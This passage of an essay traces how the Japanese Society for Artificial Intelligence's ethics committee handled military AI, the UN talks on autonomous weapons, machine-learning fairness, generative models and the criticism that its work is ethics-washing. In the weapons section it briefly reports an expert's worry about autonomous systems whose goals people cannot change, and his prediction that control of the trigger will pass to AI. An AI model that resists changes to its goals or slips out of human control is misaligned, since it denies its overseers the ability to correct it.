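The committee took up national security, as Matsuo had hoped, in a session at the society's annual conference on 5 June 2018. The programme entry, JSAI's *AIに関わる安全保障技術をめぐる世界の潮流* (2018), lists the session as 100 minutes long and open to the public.

The committee explained its choice in JSAI's *【開催報告】2018年度人工知能学会全国大会 企画セッション「AIに関わる安全保障技術を巡る世界の潮流」(2018/6/5)* (2018), the report of the session. It had spent two years on the responsibilities of experts, and people had pointed out that AI ethics covered much more. Ema also gave recent examples. Over 3,000 Google employees had asked their chief executive to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. AI researchers including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton had threatened to stop cooperating with KAIST, a South Korean university, over research on killer robots. Ema said people needed material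 to understand who was arguing about what. This modest aim suited the lack of debate that Shiono had complained about a year earlier.

Heigo Sato, a professor at Takushoku University, told the audience not to expect robots like the Terminator. Sato described AI as an "enabler" that makes existing weapons systems faster and more accurate, from supply lines to battlefield management. The main example was NATO's targeting cycle, in which a military finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects it, engages it and assesses the result. Each step needs different technology, and fast computing can help with all of them.

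Sato thought Project Maven was closer to intelligence work than to combat because it sorted more images and audio than people could get through. Many companies do much the same with data from other sources. Israel's Iron Dome goes further and intercepts attacks on cities automatically, since people cannot react quickly enough. Some other defensive systems strike the source of hostile radio signals, and nobody had settled whether those were autonomous weapons.

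Sato's account is more useful to an engineer than Gal's 2017 remark that technology is neutral, because it identifies where civilian work can become part of an attack. It also makes refusal harder, because someone who would never work on a missile may already have written the software that sorts a drone's pictures.

Kentaro Minami, who handled the UN weapons talks for Japan's Foreign Ministry, then answered much of what Shiono had asked Gal about regulation abroad. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons with inhumane effects. Government experts had met for only about ten days in total, and any country could block a decision. The experts had put off defining autonomous weapons because it is hard to define something that does not yet exist. They seemed to agree that humans must be involved, but not on where in the cycle.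 They also had not decided whether to cover defensive systems, or whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer was responsible.

Minami said Japan had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. Japan wanted to keep the talks within the convention and did not want careless regulation to hold back civilian technology.

Takeda, who was taking over from Matsuo as chair that month, said in closing the session that no researcher could treat military and security questions as somebody else's business. This in effect answered yes to Shiono's 2017 question about whether researchers should have to think about weapons. But Takeda did not say what researchers should refuse to do.

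### The weapons debate in 2025 and 2026

The UN talks moved slowly after that. Governments approved guiding principles in 2019, according to *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, a review by the lawyer Arimoto (2025) for a Japanese journal on export controls. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, international humanitarian law applies in full, and governments should not anthropomorphise the technology. Article 9, which treats AI as a possible member of society, would be hard to reconcile with the last of these.

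In 2023, 88 countries, including China and Russia, took part in the expert group, which agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. This agreement was not a treaty. The UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report, and in July 2024 he called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. When Arimoto wrote in July 2025, governments still had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Japan had by then defined them as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. It had also submitted draft articles on prohibitions and restrictions with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea.

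Kurihara, a panellist in 2017, said then that AI was still a tool. By 2025 he was much less confident that people would stay in charge. In *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* (Kurihara, 2025), slides for a Japanese association on security and trade, he predicted that AI would stop being a tool and that people would eventually leave the trigger to it. He argues that if an opponent lets AI decide, a human will be slower and make more mistakes. Strict controls also make a system less adaptable, and the more adaptable side has the advantage, so each side hands more control to AI.

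The argument explains the pressure on armies well but does not prove they will give in. One reason they might not, which Sato had mentioned, is that a military fights for political ends and does not want a weapon that might depart from them. Kurihara listed similar worries, including unexpected behaviour in swarms and autonomous systems whose goals people cannot change.

He also told academics that awareness of dual use alone changes nothing, and that they would have to design their research with it in mind and talk to the people concerned. This is a fair criticism of Takeda's 2018 appeal and of much of what the panel said in 2017.

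James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) draws on official documents and interviews with three members of government expert committees. One interviewee recalled that the government council drafting Japan's national AI principles had discussed banning military AI, in the spirit of the constitution's clause renouncing war. Most members hesitated because the subject was so political, and the council dropped the idea to keep the principles acceptable abroad. It published them in March 2019, less than two years after Shiono's complaint. Some debate was evidently taking place by then, but the public could not have learned of it from the principles.

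### Machine learning and fairness

The committee's next large event was a symposium in Tokyo on 9 January 2020. It organised the event with machine learning groups from two other learned societies, one for software science and one for electronics and communications. Ema wrote in JSAI's report that the symposium was held because of wide public concern, in Japan and abroad, about how machine learning affects fairness.

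An earlier statement, dated 9 December 2019, declared that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions and that researchers were working on machine learning that could contribute to fairness. The researchers also acknowledged their own responsibility and proposed to discuss the subject with people outside their usual circles.

The first declaration is weaker than it looks. A bank may describe its scoring program as an aid to its staff, but if the staff always accept the score, the program in effect makes the decision. Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks, who explained the statement's origins at the symposium, took a stricter line in an essay for AI researchers, writing that they must not dismiss harm by saying that technology itself bears no responsibility. Maruyama wrote that they should explain the technology correctly, study the real threats and face the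 awkward questions their work uncovers.

The speakers at the symposium went further than the statement. Toshihiro Kamishima, of a national research institute, used concrete cases to explain how bias gets into data and models. Ema pointed out that principles can conflict in practice, for example when improving fairness reduces accuracy. In the discussion, panellists distinguished a fair process from a fair result and said that nobody should ignore a form of discrimination merely because it is legal or absent from political debate. This last point is stronger than anything in Article 4 of the Ethical Guidelines.

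More than 300 people came to the symposium, most of them from companies. Ema concluded that users and legal, publicity and sales departments also needed somewhere to think about fairness. The 2017 guidelines had left those departments out. The symposium gave them no duties, but it at least treated fairness as a problem that involved them.

### The AI ELSI Award

In June 2019, the committee provisionally announced the AI ELSI Award and held a conference session called "Is there freedom in AI research?". According to JSAI's notices, it chose the first winners that November, after extending the deadline. A second round followed in 2021 and 2022. The third opened in January 2025, and the committee did not report the selection until 29 May 2026.

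An award suits a learned society that does not want to police its members, because the society can praise good work without judging bad work. But an award has little effect on a company that does not care about winning it.

### The 2023 message on generative models

JSAI published its message on large generative models on 25 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The title in JSAI's list of notices presents it as a message from the whole society, which gives it a more official standing than the Draft Code of Ethics had. The committee posted the message on its website, but the notice does not name an author or an addressee. The notice is therefore not evidence that the society had begun to ask anything of companies or users.

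Generative models had made the question more pressing. The preamble to the 2017 guidelines defines AI researchers broadly, as people who research, design, develop, operate or teach AI. JSAI asked them to do their utmost to make AI beneficial and to learn humbly from society. Under the guidelines, members should inform and warn users, but users and companies have no duties of their own.

Suppose a chatbot on a shop's website invents a refund policy. The model's developer may be a foreign firm, and the shop's manager has probably never heard of JSAI. If a member of the society helped install the chatbot, Article 6 requires that person to explain its limits. The guidelines place no obligations on the manager who decided to use it anyway, or on a customer who uses it to write fake reviews.

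Six weeks later, the electronics and communications society, whose machine learning group had helped run the fairness symposium, stated its position. In *President's statement*, its president, Kawazoe (2023), wrote that it was undesirable to stop generative AI research unthinkingly. Kawazoe said researchers should check their training data carefully for legal and ethical problems, but considered the use of finished models a matter for social and policy discussion. The society would offer its technical expertise to help solve the problems that arose.

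Kawazoe's position is clearer about data than JSAI's 2017 guidelines, but it gives researchers less responsibility once a system is in use. The guidelines also require JSAI members to warn society of dangers and try to prevent misuse, which can only happen after people start using the system. Neither text specifies when a company should not release a model.

### The 2026 anniversary proposal

JSAI posted its anniversary proposal on 13 June 2026, the day after the end of its fortieth annual conference, held in Gunma and online (JSAI, 2026). The title again names the society, not the committee, and calls the document a *teigen*, which usually means a recommendation to others, such as a government or the public. The 2017 guidelines were instructions to the society's own members, so the word suggests a wider audience. But JSAI does not identify that audience in its notice, and the title mentions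 neither companies nor users.

In an inaugural address published by JSAI, the society's president, Yoichi Motomura, writes that the "democratization of AI" is accelerating, meaning that anyone can readily use the technology. If so, a code for researchers covers a shrinking share of the people whose choices matter. The society could write duties for users and companies, but it has no power over either group. It could probably achieve more by persuading a regulator or a large customer to adopt its advice. Gal had made a similar point to Shiono, that technical standards can become binding.

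### Is ELSI a cover for technological optimism?

Wright makes the most serious criticism of this kind of work. ELSI came to Japan from the Human Genome Project in the United States and became the government's standard approach to the ethics of new technology. Wright argues that ELSI treats ethics as something to add once a technology is under way, so that society will accept the technology. ELSI therefore suits "Society 5.0", the government's vision of a highly digital society that has overcome its social problems, while concealing a conservative approach that leaves existing inequality and discrimination in place. Wright calls the result ethics-washing on a national scale.

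Wright's opening example is JSAI. Wright reports that Ema successfully lobbied the society for an ethics committee after the row over the journal cover. This is much stronger evidence that the row led to the committee than the anonymous comment of 2017. Wright also mentions that the committee included the unnamed director of a private consulting company, evidently Shiono. The final guidelines nevertheless did not address sexism, and Wright concludes that the committee treated public criticism as a failure of communication.

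The documents support part of this. The final text omits the draft's explicit mention of sex discrimination. At the 2020 symposium, Takeda stressed the need to dispel misunderstandings about machine learning. The record of the later events includes no means of enforcing the guidelines.

Wright's complaint that science fiction distracts from present harm is fair about Article 9 but not about the later events, where Sato talked about weapons already in use and Kamishima about bias in real data. According to JSAI's notices, the committee also reported on a symposium about diversity and inclusion among AI researchers in February 2021. That was late, seven years after the cover, but the symposium covered the subject that Wright says the guidelines avoided.

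The committee also has links to the government. The communications ministry drew on the committee's work when it set the agenda for its own AI panel, and several of the same experts took part. Minami's warning against careless regulation, given at the committee's invitation, was also the government's position. However, the committee could invite an official to explain a policy without endorsing it, and most of Wright's evidence concerns government bodies. Wright also quotes a complaint by Ema, a committee member, that women made up only 13.8 per cent of the people who wrote the national AI principles, which suggests that the committee did not exist to serve the government's optimism.
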